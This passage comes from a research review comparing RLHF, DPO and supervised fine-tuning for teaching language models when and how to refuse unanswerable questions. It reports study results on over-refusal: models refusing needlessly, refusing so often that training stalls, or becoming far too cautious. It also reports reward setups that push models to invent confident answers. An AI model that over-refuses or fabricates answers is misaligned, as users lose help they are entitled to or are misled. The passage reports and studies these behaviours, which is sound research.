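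*TruthRL* (2025) uses c = 1 as a training reward. This can cause the opposite problem, too many refusals. *KARL* (2026) describes how some algorithms score several replies to the same question against each other. Early in training, many of these groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the refusals always score higher. The model may then refuse so often that every reply in a group earns the same score, and learning stops.

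When the reward comes from human comparisons, nobody sets c directly. Annotators who always rank a right answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last would produce the same rankings whether c was 0.1 or 9, although the thresholds would be 0.09 and 0.9. Schulman made the related criticism that a reward model built from rankings can predict which answer is better but gives a poor signal of how much better it is.

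Annotators also miss errors. If they catch a fraction d of the wrong answers and treat the rest as right, the threshold falls to 1 − 1/(d(1 + c)), or to 0 if that is negative.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold if annotators catch every error | If they catch half | If they catch a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

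With a penalty of 3, feedback from annotators who catch only a quarter of the errors gives the model no incentive to refuse. Annotators would easily miss an invented opening time for a bakery if they didn't look it up. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference from them.

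Post-training may also make a model's confidence a less reliable sign that its answer is right. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers with an average probability of at least 0.95 per token were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. In the one model family they tracked through each stage, SFT concentrated probability on fewer answers, and preference training then widened the top answer's lead. A model can't apply a threshold of 0.75 if its wrong answers get probabilities as high as its right ones. But the study measured confidence rather than refusals, and the models had gone through general post-training, so preference data that specifically reward abstaining might have a different effect.

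This scoring rule doesn't reward better-worded refusals, because every refusal scores 0. If a refusal instead scores u points for its usefulness, the threshold becomes (c + u)/(1 + c). With c = 1 and u = 0.2, it rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The model should then refuse slightly more often, because its refusals are useful to the user. People who compare refusals can supply a value for u, but a program that only checks answers against a key can't.

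### Judging a refusal may be easier than writing one

An annotator who would struggle to write a tactful reply to someone in distress may still be able to tell immediately which of two replies is kinder. If so, comparisons could teach a model to write better refusals than its annotators can. There is little direct evidence on this. The two students who graded crisis refusals for Barmina and colleagues mostly disagreed about their quality, which suggests that judging is also hard, at least on a five-point scale.

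Even if people judge well, a reward model can't add to what they know, because it learns from their comparisons and only extends those judgments to new replies. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this objection. It proves that RLHF and DPO produce the same model if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum. Under those conditions, a separate reward model would make training more expensive without improving the result.

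In their experiments, however, using a reward model helped. They trained small models to write summaries, using the same human comparisons, starting model and optimizer throughout. They trained one version directly on the comparisons. For the other, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version that used a reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

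Swamy's team tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, which suggests that the extra samples themselves did not make the difference. The explanation their tests did not rule out is that a fairly simple rule can recognize a good summary even though writing one is complicated. The reward model learns this rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among models that do well by it. If this is right, the advantage should vanish when writing is as simple as judging. For two-word summaries, it shrank to about one percentage point.

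If every good refusal looks like "I can't help with that," a reward model should add little, because that sentence is about as easy to write as to judge. A refusal that explains what is missing and where to find it has to fit the particular question, so a reward model has more room to improve it. This is an extrapolation from experiments that compared two kinds of preference training on summaries and included no refusals.

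Developers can also benefit from people's judgment without reinforcement learning. They can let an annotator pick the best of n replies and use SFT on the winners (best-of-n sampling), much as Meta did with a reward model for Llama 2. In the earlier bakery example, the SFT model gave the informative refusal 10 percent of the time. If it writes eight replies, the chance that at least one is the informative refusal is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent, so a model that learned to reproduce the winners would give that refusal 57 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues mention projects that repeatedly fine-tune a model on a careful selection of its own outputs. Such data contain comparisons, so a study that finds no difference between RLHF and this kind of SFT hasn't shown that comparisons are useless.

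### Learning from the model's own replies

SFT trains a model on text written by people, but when the model is used, it continues text it has written itself. If it begins a reply with "The bakery opens at," no example refusal shows it how to continue. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own complete replies, so the model becomes less likely to start a reply in a way that leads to an invented time.

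Practice usually helps learners because they learn to recover from their own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues question whether this applies to language models, which can't delete a word once they have written it. A model can still learn to avoid a bad opening, or to correct itself in the next sentence. But the scores on its new replies come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so they contain no new human judgments.

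The collapse Razin and colleagues observed shows that training on the model's own replies isn't enough. Every pair in their main dataset came from the model they were training, but they collected and labeled the replies only once, before training began. When the model started to comply with unsafe requests, no new labels penalized it. Sampling new replies during training might have exposed the problem, provided the reward model scored compliance below refusal.

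Reinforcement learning can't reward a refusal that the model never writes, so Goldberg suggests starting with SFT on some "I don't know" answers. Goldberg uses "reinforcement learning" for any training with an external scorer, which can be a program, so this argument supports feedback on the model's replies but doesn't favor human feedback in particular.

### What the arguments predict

| Argument | Decision to refuse | Wording of the refusal |
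|---|---|---|
| Comparisons mark some responses as bad | Fewer invented answers and false refusals, if the data include them as rejected responses | Fewer hard refusals, if the data compare refusals with each other |
| Annotators don't know what the model knows | Better decisions on questions of knowledge, with a smaller gain if the SFT examples already match what the model knows | No gain |
| Judging is easier than writing | Little gain, because an annotator can easily show that a request calls for a refusal | Better wording, mostly where the refusal must fit the user's situation; best-of-n sampling with SFT may do as well |
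| Reinforcement learning acts on the model's own replies | Fewer of the errors that the SFT model actually makes | Better wording, if the reward favors useful refusals and the model sometimes writes them |

The predictions about wording depend on someone having judged which of two refusals is better. Pairs that compare a refusal with an invented answer don't include that judgment.

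## What does the study that claims the benefit most directly show?

*Contextual Candor* (Robinson and Rivera, June 2025) makes the most direct claim that human feedback improves the wording of refusals. Its method, Reinforced Unanswerability Learning (RUL), deals only with cannot-refusals, for questions that the passages supplied by a search system don't answer. Human raters gave RUL's refusals an average of 4.6 out of 5, against 2.5 for a comparison model. That gap is very large, but the study gives no way to tell how much of it, if any, came from human feedback.

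### How RUL works

RUL adds a small classifier, called a "head," to a language model. The model turns the question and the retrieved text into a list of numbers, and the head uses that list to estimate the probability that the text contains the answer. If the probability falls below a threshold, the model should refuse.

The head first scores each sentence. RUL then combines the sentence scores into a score for each paragraph, and the paragraph scores into one for the whole ranking (the list of passages the search returned). Both steps use a weighted average whose weights are learned in training, a technique called attention. Suppose one sentence in a paragraph scores 0.9 and four others score 0.1. A plain average gives 0.26. If the learned weights are 80 percent for the first sentence and 5 percent for each of the others, the paragraph scores 0.74. With a threshold of 0.5, only the weighted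 version would count the question as answerable.

The first training stage is SFT on a dataset that Robinson and Rivera built and named Enhanced-CAsT-Answerability (ECA). Each unanswerable question in it comes with an example refusal that explains what is missing and suggests a follow-up. The loss has two parts:

loss = λ₁ × (error of the head) + λ₂ × (SFT loss on the example response)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. The second part trains the model to imitate informative refusals before any annotator has compared two responses.

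The researchers then applied standard RLHF, with a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. They also "biased" the reward model toward refusals that are clear, give a reason and possibly suggest a next step, but they don't explain how they did this.

The paper doesn't describe the experiment in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. It doesn't say which reinforcement learning algorithm was used. It gives PPO and DPO as examples, with an "e.g.", but only PPO uses the separate reward model it describes. One baseline is "Llama-2-70B Chat, Mistral-7B Instruct, or a similarly scaled" model, although the first of these is ten times the size of the second. The paper also never names the language model that RUL is built on.

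### The reported results

Robinson and Rivera compared RUL with a language model that had no extra training (the "zero-shot" model) and with the same model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading-comprehension questions.

| Measure | Zero-shot model | Model tuned on SQuAD 2.0 | RUL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the decision, whole ranking | 0.669 | 0.712 | 0.910 |
| Share of unanswerable questions refused | 0.550 | 0.685 | 0.920 |
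| Overlap with the correct answer (F1), answerable questions | 0.654 | 0.721 | 0.785 |
| Helpfulness and appropriateness of refusals, 1 to 5 | not rated | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Reason and suggestion, 0 to 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Average length of a refusal, in tokens | 8.5 | 12.1 | 25.7 |

The researchers also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see how much worse it did. Ranking-level accuracy fell from 0.910 to 0.875 without the learned weights and to 0.890 without RLHF. They conclude that RLHF is "indispensable" for producing helpful refusals.

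The ablation can't support that conclusion, because it measures only decision accuracy, which doesn't depend on how a refusal is worded.

It is also unclear why RLHF would raise this score. The reward depends on the text the model writes, not on the head's probability. The head's input is the language model's internal representations, so reinforcement learning could indirectly lower the head's accuracy just as easily as raise it. Goldberg and Schulman's argument that reinforcement learning improves decisions concerns questions a model answers from memory, so it doesn't explain a gain on questions about a supplied text.

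### The comparison nobody rated

Only the human ratings and the count of reasons and suggestions measure the wording of refusals, and both compare RUL with the model tuned on SQuAD 2.0. That model had no RLHF, but its example refusals also differed from RUL's.

For SQuAD 2.0, described in *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write more than 50,000 questions that a given paragraph seems to answer but doesn't. One question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whales. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, and also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is a tempting wrong answer. The dataset marks such questions as unanswerable but contains no refusal text, and a system gets full credit for abstaining in any form.

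A model tuned on these data therefore has no explanations or suggestions to imitate, while RUL's SFT stage provides both. Raters judged refusals partly on whether they gave a reason or a suggestion, so one would expect RUL to win easily even if its second stage had no effect.

RLHF accounts for 0.1 of the 2.1-point gap if the SFT-only version of RUL would have scored 4.5, and for 1.6 if it would have scored 3.0. The published results fit both cases equally well. Robinson and Rivera already had the SFT-only model from the ablation, and scoring a hundred or so of its refusals would probably have been enough to distinguish the two cases.

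Some of the gap may also come from invented answers rather than the wording of refusals. The SQuAD model refused only 68.5 percent of the unanswerable questions, and the researchers don't say whether raters also scored the answers it invented for the rest. Suppose they did, and gave every invented answer the lowest score, 1. The refusals alone would then average about 3.2 for the SQuAD model and 4.9 for RUL, so the gap would shrink from 2.1 points to 1.7. Better wording would still explain most of the difference, but the RUL model could have learned that wording from the example refusals.

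Robinson and Rivera describe the raters as independent and unaware of which model wrote each response, which is good practice. They don't report how many raters there were, how many responses each one scored or how well they agreed. Such omissions are common. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reviews human evaluations from a 2019 language-processing conference and finds that the number of ratings per item was missing for 34 percent of the experiments and the number of raters for 28 percent. The gap between these two models is 2.1 points, so even a small panel would probably have found a real difference. The missing numbers matter more for the ablation, where the gap is small.

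### How many questions a two-point gap needs

Robinson and Rivera don't give the size of their test set, so nobody can tell whether the fall from 0.910 to 0.890 is more than chance. But one can work out how large the test would have to be. If two versions answer separate, independent sets of n questions, with accuracies p and q, the standard error of the difference is

√[ (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n ]

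A difference is significant at the 5 percent level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × (0.910 × 0.090 + 0.890 × 0.110) / 0.020² ≈ 1,730

Each version would need about 1,730 questions for an observed two-point gap to be statistically significant. Detecting a true two-point gap 80 percent of the time would take about 3,530 questions per version, because chance can make the observed gap smaller than the true one.

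Testing both versions on the same questions can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference question by question, so that questions that are easy or hard for both models add no noise. If RUL alone was right on 4 percent of the questions and the SFT-only version alone was right on 2 percent, about 570 shared questions would be enough for statistical significance. The researchers presumably used one test set for both versions, but they don't report how often the two disagreed.

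The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and here they may not be. ECA extends TREC CAsT, a benchmark of conversational searches. Łajewska and Balog (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation*, had already used this benchmark to build a test of the same kind, and their rankings were not independent. They had only 38 test questions. For each one, they took about ten passages, half of them relevant, and formed every possible set of three. This produced 4,539 rankings, but each question accounts for about 120 of them, and many of those share passages.

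Miller gives a correction for such clusters, which tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. If scores on two rankings for the same question had a correlation of just 0.1, the 4,539 rankings would give only as much information as about 350 independent ones, well short of 1,730.

Łajewska and Balog's rankings are also unbalanced. At least one passage contains an answer in 4,035 of them, or 88.9 percent, so a program that always replied "answerable" would be right that often. If ECA has a similar mix, the SFT-only version's 0.890 is about what that program would score. Robinson and Rivera don't report ECA's mix.

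### A second study with a fixed refusal

*Harnessing RLHF for Robust Unanswerability Recognition and Trustworthy Response Generation in LLMs* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, July 2025) appeared a month after *Contextual Candor*. It describes a similar method, Self-Aware LLM for Unanswerability (SALU), and uses Chinese questions. SALU has no separate head. During SFT, the model learns to answer when a passage contains the answer and to produce one predefined phrase when it doesn't.

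RLHF then uses a reward model trained on human comparisons. The researchers designed it to give high scores to correct answers and to the exact refusal phrase, and low scores to invented answers. They also use a formula to adjust the reward for confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the response's tokens, so part of the reward does not come from annotators. The adjustment lowers the reward for an invented answer more when the model is confident, and raises the reward for a confident refusal.

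They report how often each system invented an answer to an unanswerable question:

| System | Invented answers |
|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned only to answer questions | 88.7% |
| The same model, with a separate classifier that can override it | 15.2% |
| SALU without RLHF | 8.9% |
| SALU with RLHF | 1.3% |

Unlike the gap in the RUL ablation, the gap in this one is large enough that it would be statistically significant with about a hundred questions per version. If the figures are taken at face value, the example refusals produced most of the improvement, from 88.7 to 8.9 percent, and RLHF removed most of what was left. But the figures don't include a matching false refusal rate for the version without RLHF, so RLHF may have just made the model refuse more requests of every kind.

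The result is not evidence about how refusals are worded, because SALU can refuse only with a fixed phrase. When someone uses the system, any other output counts as an answer. If the model said it didn't know which street the bakery was on and suggested a map service, SALU would treat that as a factual answer. Training that rewards the exact phrase would, if anything, discourage informative refusals.

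Both systems refuse with a predefined message, but human raters gave SALU 4.8 out of 5 for how appropriately it refused and the system with the separate classifier 4.0. The difference must come from how often each one refused, the choice of message, or chance. A rating like this can evidently rise by 0.8 points without any model learning to explain itself better.

Even the effect on decisions is hard to accept, because the figures in Lin and colleagues' paper contradict each other. In their main results, SALU has a recall of 0.934 for unanswerable questions, so it failed to refuse 6.6 percent of them. By the system's own rule, each of those failures is an answer that the passages don't support. That failure rate is five times the 1.3 percent they report for invented answers, and close to the 8.9 percent they report without RLHF. The model trained only to answer questions has a recall of 0.710,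 so it should have invented answers to about 29 percent of the unanswerable questions, but they report 88.7 percent. A different sample of questions might explain some of this, but they don't mention one.

Another pair of the study's figures is impossible under its own definitions. For the model trained only to answer, the study reports an overall accuracy of 0.736 and a decision accuracy of 0.651. A question counts toward overall accuracy if the model answers it correctly or rightly refuses it. Both require the right decision about whether to answer, so overall accuracy can't exceed decision accuracy.

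### Baseline figures from another paper

Both studies use a classifier built on BERT, an older and smaller language model, as a baseline. Robinson and Rivera say they tested it on ECA, while Lin and colleagues tested it on their own Chinese dataset. Both report accuracies of 0.752 for sentences, 0.891 for paragraphs and 0.829 for rankings. It would be an extraordinary coincidence for two different datasets, apparently in two languages, to produce results that match to three decimal places.

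The same three numbers appear in Łajewska and Balog's paper, published the year before, but there 0.891 and 0.829 are both accuracies for whole rankings. The original classifier scored each sentence, then combined the scores by taking either the highest or the average, first within a passage and then across the ranking. The two accuracies come from different combinations of these methods. The classifier's accuracy on single passages was much lower, at 0.634 or 0.589. Three of the figures for RUL's zero-shot baseline also match the older paper's results for GPT-3.5, although Robinson and Rivera describe that baseline as a Llama or Mistral model.

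| Accuracy | What Łajewska and Balog measured | Robinson and Rivera's label | Lin and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.752 | BERT, sentences | BERT, sentences | BERT, sentences |
| 0.891 | BERT, rankings (highest, then average) | BERT, paragraphs | BERT, paragraphs |
| 0.829 | BERT, rankings (average, then average) | BERT, rankings | BERT, rankings |
| 0.787 | GPT-3.5, passages | Zero-shot model, sentences | not used |
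| 0.839 | GPT-3.5, rankings (from its verdicts on passages) | Zero-shot model, paragraphs | not used |
| 0.669 | GPT-3.5, rankings (judged directly) | Zero-shot model, rankings | not used |

These baselines almost certainly come from Łajewska and Balog's results, not from new experiments. Researchers often reuse published baselines, but they have to say so and test their own system on the same data. Robinson and Rivera cite the older paper without saying the numbers come from it, and Lin and colleagues don't cite it.

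The wrong labels also make RUL look better than it should. Its ranking-level accuracy of 0.910 seems to beat BERT by 8.1 points, but it leads BERT's best ranking-level result, 0.891, by only 1.9 points, and the SFT-only version doesn't lead at all. Even this comparison is doubtful, because the two systems were tested on different test sets.

The two papers share other errors. Both cite a paper on computer chip layout as the source for the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. They also both cite a paper on video for GPT-3 and one on patent text for RLHF. The two papers have no authors in common, but the matching errors suggest that parts of their texts have a common source, so the papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. Robinson and Rivera also misread their own results when they write that RUL gained most on contradictory and ambiguous questions.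 The gain on ambiguous questions was 17 percentage points, the smallest gain among the three question types they tested.

Nobody can check the new models' scores, because neither team links to any data or code, and the figures that readers can check against an earlier source have the wrong labels. The new scores may still be correct, but the ratings of 4.6 and 2.5 are only weak evidence that RUL's refusals were better and no evidence that human feedback caused any improvement.

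## Does preference training beat supervised fine-tuning when the model lacks the answer?

Preference training sometimes beats supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at teaching a model when to refuse. In direct comparisons, preference training and reinforcement learning have sometimes beaten SFT by wide margins and sometimes lost to it by wide margins. The outcome depends mainly on what the training rewarded and how many example refusals the SFT model had learned from. There is much less evidence on how well the refusals are worded. The RUL and SALU studies included human ratings, but most other studies of refusals where the model cannot answer use a language model or a program to judge the responses.

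### Declining when people would dislike the answer

Before ChatGPT's release, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) described GopherCite, a model that backs each answer with a quotation from a web page. The researchers used a reward model, trained on people's comparisons of answers, both to train GopherCite and to decide whether to show an answer. If an answer's score fell below a threshold, the system declined to answer.

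Human raters judged 80 percent of the system's answers to a set of factual questions good. When the system declined to answer the lowest-scoring third of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose to 90 percent. On questions that call for longer explanations, that share rose from 67 to 80 percent.

These figures also show that the system withheld many good answers. Out of 100 factual questions, it had good answers to 80. It kept about 67 answers, of which 60 were good, so about 20 of the 33 it withheld were good, and about 60 percent of its refusals were false refusals. By the threshold rule for abstaining, withholding those answers is worthwhile only if the harm of a bad answer is more than 1.5 times the benefit of a good one. For the longer explanations, about 41 percent of the withheld answers were good, and declining is worthwhile once the harm of a bad answer reaches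 0.7 times the benefit of a good one.

Scores learned from human judgments could therefore identify weaker answers, though not very precisely. But the raters judged answers rather than refusals, and these figures compare one system with and without the option to decline, so they can't show whether RLHF beats SFT.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues compared preference training with SFT in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024). They asked a Llama 2 chat model trivia questions to find out which ones it could answer. For SFT, they trained it to answer those questions and to give a fixed refusal to the rest. For DPO and PPO, they built pairs in which a correct answer ranked above the refusal on questions the model knew, and the refusal ranked above a wrong answer on questions it didn't. An answer key determined the ranking, so nobody compared two refusals, and there was no wording to improve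 because the refusal was always the same.

Supervised fine-tuning made the model start needlessly refusing questions it could have answered. The preference methods reduced these refusals, as one would expect, since they directly penalize them.

### Refusals as examples and as preferences

Cheng's team used the same kind of refusals for SFT and preference training. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested which stage works better with such refusals. They wanted Llama 3 8B to decline questions that depend on the current date or on events after its training data ends, such as what a country's unemployment rate was "last month." Llama 3 70B wrote about 2,000 such questions from news articles, and short refusals explaining what was wrong with each.

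The model declined 12.1 percent of 200 test questions when trained without these refusals, 66.8 percent when the researchers added them to the SFT data, and 21.6 percent when they added them to the DPO data instead. The difference can't be explained by the refusals being a smaller share of the DPO data, because they made up about 3 percent of it and 1 percent of the SFT data.

A likely reason is that DPO's loss can fall while the refusal is still rare, whereas SFT keeps raising the refusal's probability until the model writes it.

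The experiment shows that DPO is a poor substitute for example refusals. DPO usually follows SFT, but the experiment doesn't show what it would add to a model that had already learned to refuse through SFT. For this comparison, the researchers report only the refusal rate on questions the model should refuse, so the SFT model might also have learned to refuse questions it should answer. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with the researchers' labels about 95 percent of the time on this kind of question, but it judged only whether the model had refused.

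A newer and larger comparison found a similar pattern in models that take images as well as text. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on 10,000 examples, then asked them 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying image. Some rested on a false premise, for instance, and others needed context from outside the image.

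The researchers compared SFT with three kinds of preference training, DPO, ORPO and SimPO. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss, so it still trains the model to imitate the preferred response. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't measure change against a frozen copy of the starting model. The researchers describe the training data mainly by its size, so it is unclear whether people chose any of the preferred responses. A language model, Qwen3.5, judged all the replies.

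| Model | Before training | SFT | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 40.4% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 31.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 88.7% | 38.9% |

The two methods that imitate example responses raised the refusal rate to between 84 and 95 percent in every model. DPO came close in only one model, and SimPO had little effect.

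### Replies that refuse and answer at once

The SFT models' refusal rates overstate how well they refused, because many of their refusals also included an attempted answer. On the bakery question, such a reply might be "I can't tell when it opens, but it's probably 7 a.m." For the smallest model, 27.9 percent of replies after SFT combined a refusal with an attempted answer, compared with 2.1 percent after DPO.

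The judge gave each reply one main label and separately flagged mixed replies, but it applied the labels inconsistently. Its definitions count a reply that refuses and then answers as an attempted answer, yet at least 140 of the 251 mixed replies from the smallest SFT model carried a refusal label. The published counts therefore give only a range for the number of clean refusals, meaning those that make no attempt to answer. The table below shows the lowest and highest possible shares of clean refusals. It also covers a second test, in which the researchers put an instruction before the question telling the model to refuse, with an explanation, if the image had too little evidence.

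| Model | SFT | DPO | SFT with instruction | DPO with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 60–72% | 38–40% | 69% | 69–75% |
| InternVL3-8B | 73–83% | 30–31% | 76–77% | 68–70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77–82% | 65–76% | 85% | 79–86% |

Without the one-sentence instruction in the prompt, SFT gives more clean refusals than DPO in all three models, even under the assumptions least favorable to SFT. Adding the instruction removes most of the gap. DPO is then about level with SFT or ahead in the smallest model and behind in the middle one, while the comparison is inconclusive in Qwen.

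The test also gives little evidence about false refusals. None of the trained models refused to describe any of 176 images, and their scores on a general test of image understanding hardly changed. But "Explain what is in the image" is easy to recognize as answerable. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no answerable questions matched to the unanswerable ones, so a model that had learned to refuse every question about a person's motives, for example, could have passed.

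The study offers some evidence on wording, because the judge recorded whether each refusal cited missing evidence or gave no clear reason. Before training, 62 to 71 percent of refusals cited missing evidence, depending on the model. The share rose to 82 to 97 percent after DPO and to at least 99 percent in every model after SFT. Example refusals evidently taught the models to state a reason at least as well as preference pairs did. The label doesn't cover whether the explanation was accurate or told the user what to do next.

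### Reinforcement learning with a rule for missing evidence

SFT fares worse against reinforcement learning whose reward checks for missing evidence. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer from passages retrieved by a search system. For half the training questions, they replaced the supporting passages with related ones that didn't contain the answer. The model had to declare whether the evidence was sufficient.

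A program calculated the reward in stages, without using human preferences. A reply earned 0.5 points for the right format and another point for correctly declaring whether the evidence was sufficient. When a reply correctly declared the evidence sufficient, it earned more for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer. A wrong declaration ended the scoring, so a lucky guess without sufficient evidence earned nothing extra.

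The SFT baseline used the same constructed data. The table compares the two methods on questions about research papers (QASPER) and on questions that require combining facts from several passages (HotpotQA). The judge was another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Test and model | Missing evidence recognized, SFT | Missing evidence recognized, RL | Answerable questions right, SFT | Answerable questions right, RL |
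|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER, Qwen3-4B | 67.3% | 74.9% | 62.3% | 74.3% |
| QASPER, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0% | 74.5% | 62.8% | 70.1% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 66.2% | 84.1% | 91.6% |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 44.6% | 87.5% | 88.9% |

Reinforcement learning did better in seven of the eight comparisons. In the other, it did worse by about six points on 204 questions, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the smaller gains could be chance too.

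The SFT baseline was also rather weak. On HotpotQA, Qwen recognized 60.8 percent of the cases with missing evidence before any training, with only three worked examples in its prompt. SFT lowered that to 44.1 percent, which accounts for most of reinforcement learning's 22-point lead. The researchers suspect that SFT taught the models to copy answer templates because the training examples lacked written reasoning. Better examples might have narrowed the gap.

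Zhao and colleagues also tested TrustAlign, an existing method that uses DPO on a preference dataset built to keep answers faithful to the evidence. Qwen trained with TrustAlign recognized missing evidence in 96.6 percent of the HotpotQA cases but answered only 11.5 percent of the answerable questions correctly. The average of the two scores was 54.0 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for SFT. The two methods used different data, so this isn't a fair test of DPO, but it shows that preference training can make a model far too cautious.

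The studies also define a good response differently. In GRACE, a model that lacks evidence should say so and may then offer a tentative answer from memory. In the image study, that would count as a mixed reply, which is a flaw. A user asking about the bakery might appreciate a warning followed by a guess, or might ignore the warning and turn up at the wrong time. Neither team asked human raters to compare the two styles.

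### A test that matches DPO's objective

The clearest case of DPO beating SFT on identical data is in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paired each of 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, with sets of ten passages. Some sets included the passage that answers the question, and others left it out. Four language models wrote responses, and a fifth, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled them. When the key passage was missing, the labels always ranked declining above attempting an answer.

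They then trained two copies of Ministral-8B on 940 of these legal pairs and 1,600 pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, an existing general test for reward models. They trained one copy with DPO and the other with SFT on only the preferred responses, keeping all other settings the same.

| Test pairs | Before training | SFT | DPO | DPO's lead over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% | 12.4 points |
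| Legal | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.4 points |

These percentages come from a test that checks which of two finished responses the model assigns a higher probability to. The model doesn't write any responses itself, so the percentages aren't refusal rates. Franzone and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that DPO, unlike SFT, trains a model for exactly this ranking.

A model can fail such a test and still refuse well. Suppose a model refuses to answer the bakery question 95 percent of the time, with its refusals spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, so that each wording has a probability of about 0.1 percent. The other 5 percent of the time, it writes "It opens at 7 a.m." If a test pair contains one of the refusals and this invented answer, the model fails because the invented answer is about 50 times as probable.

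The researchers scored the general pairs by total probability, as in this example. That method favors short responses. In the original legal pairs where declining was right, the refusals averaged about 12 tokens and the rejected answers about 104, so a model could have ranked most of these pairs correctly just by preferring the shorter text. To prevent this, the researchers scored the legal pairs by average probability per token and had responses rewritten to similar lengths.

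Ministral-8B rewrote both the training pairs and the test pairs, so the DPO copy may have learned to recognize traces of the rewriting in the rejected responses. The SFT copy was never trained on those responses, so this could account for part of DPO's 33.4-point lead. The 12.4-point lead on the general pairs, which the researchers didn't rewrite, is probably the better estimate.

This is useful evidence about building reward models. On general pairs with insufficient evidence, Ministral-8B ranked the refusal first 30 percent of the time before training and 78 percent after DPO. A developer could use such a model to score another model's replies, much as GopherCite's developers used theirs. But we can't tell from these results whether the DPO copy would refuse more appropriately than the SFT copy in conversation, or word its refusals better.

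### How a reward can teach a model to stop refusing

Reinforcement learning can also reduce refusals. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of them solvable. A right answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. After training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30 percent to 8 percent.

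The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by, for example, deleting a necessary condition or making it vague. "I don't know" earned 1 point on the altered problems and still earned 0 on the rest. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems.

A short calculation explains why so small a share can matter. Let q be the chance that a problem has no answer, as far as the model can tell, and let a be the model's chance of solving it if it does have one. Refusing earns q on average, and answering earns (1 − q) × a. Refusing is therefore the better choice when

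q > a / (1 + a)

If the model is sure it could solve a valid version of the problem, it should refuse only when q is above 0.5. If it has a 10 percent chance of solving it, it should refuse once q is above 0.09. If training includes only solvable problems, q is always 0, so refusing is never the better choice. The formula also implies that the model should refuse more readily on hard problems, whether or not it has found anything missing.

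The drop in accuracy was fairly small. On four of the five tests with solvable problems, no model lost more than five percentage points. On the fifth, which has only 40 problems, models lost between three and ten points. One small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, barely learned to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30 percent of the training data.

The refusals also carried over to another subject. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99 percent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens live. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have scored just as well.

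The study has no SFT arm and accepts only the exact words "I don't know," so it can't rank the two methods or measure differences in how refusals are worded. It does show how much the reward matters. With the same model and algorithm, changing a tenth of the data raised the refusal rate from 8 to 85 percent, a larger difference than any between reinforcement learning and SFT in the GRACE experiments.

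Those experiments include a similar case with ARENA, another reinforcement learning method, whose reward makes no allowance for missing evidence. When trained with ARENA, Qwen recognized missing evidence in only 20.7 percent of the relevant QASPER questions, compared with 67.3 percent when the same starting model was trained with SFT and 74.9 percent when it was trained by reinforcement learning with the GRACE reward.

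The effect also appears in larger experiments. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer, including questions with false premises or missing details. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, where developers train reasoning models most heavily.

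### Rewarding the explanation as well as the refusal

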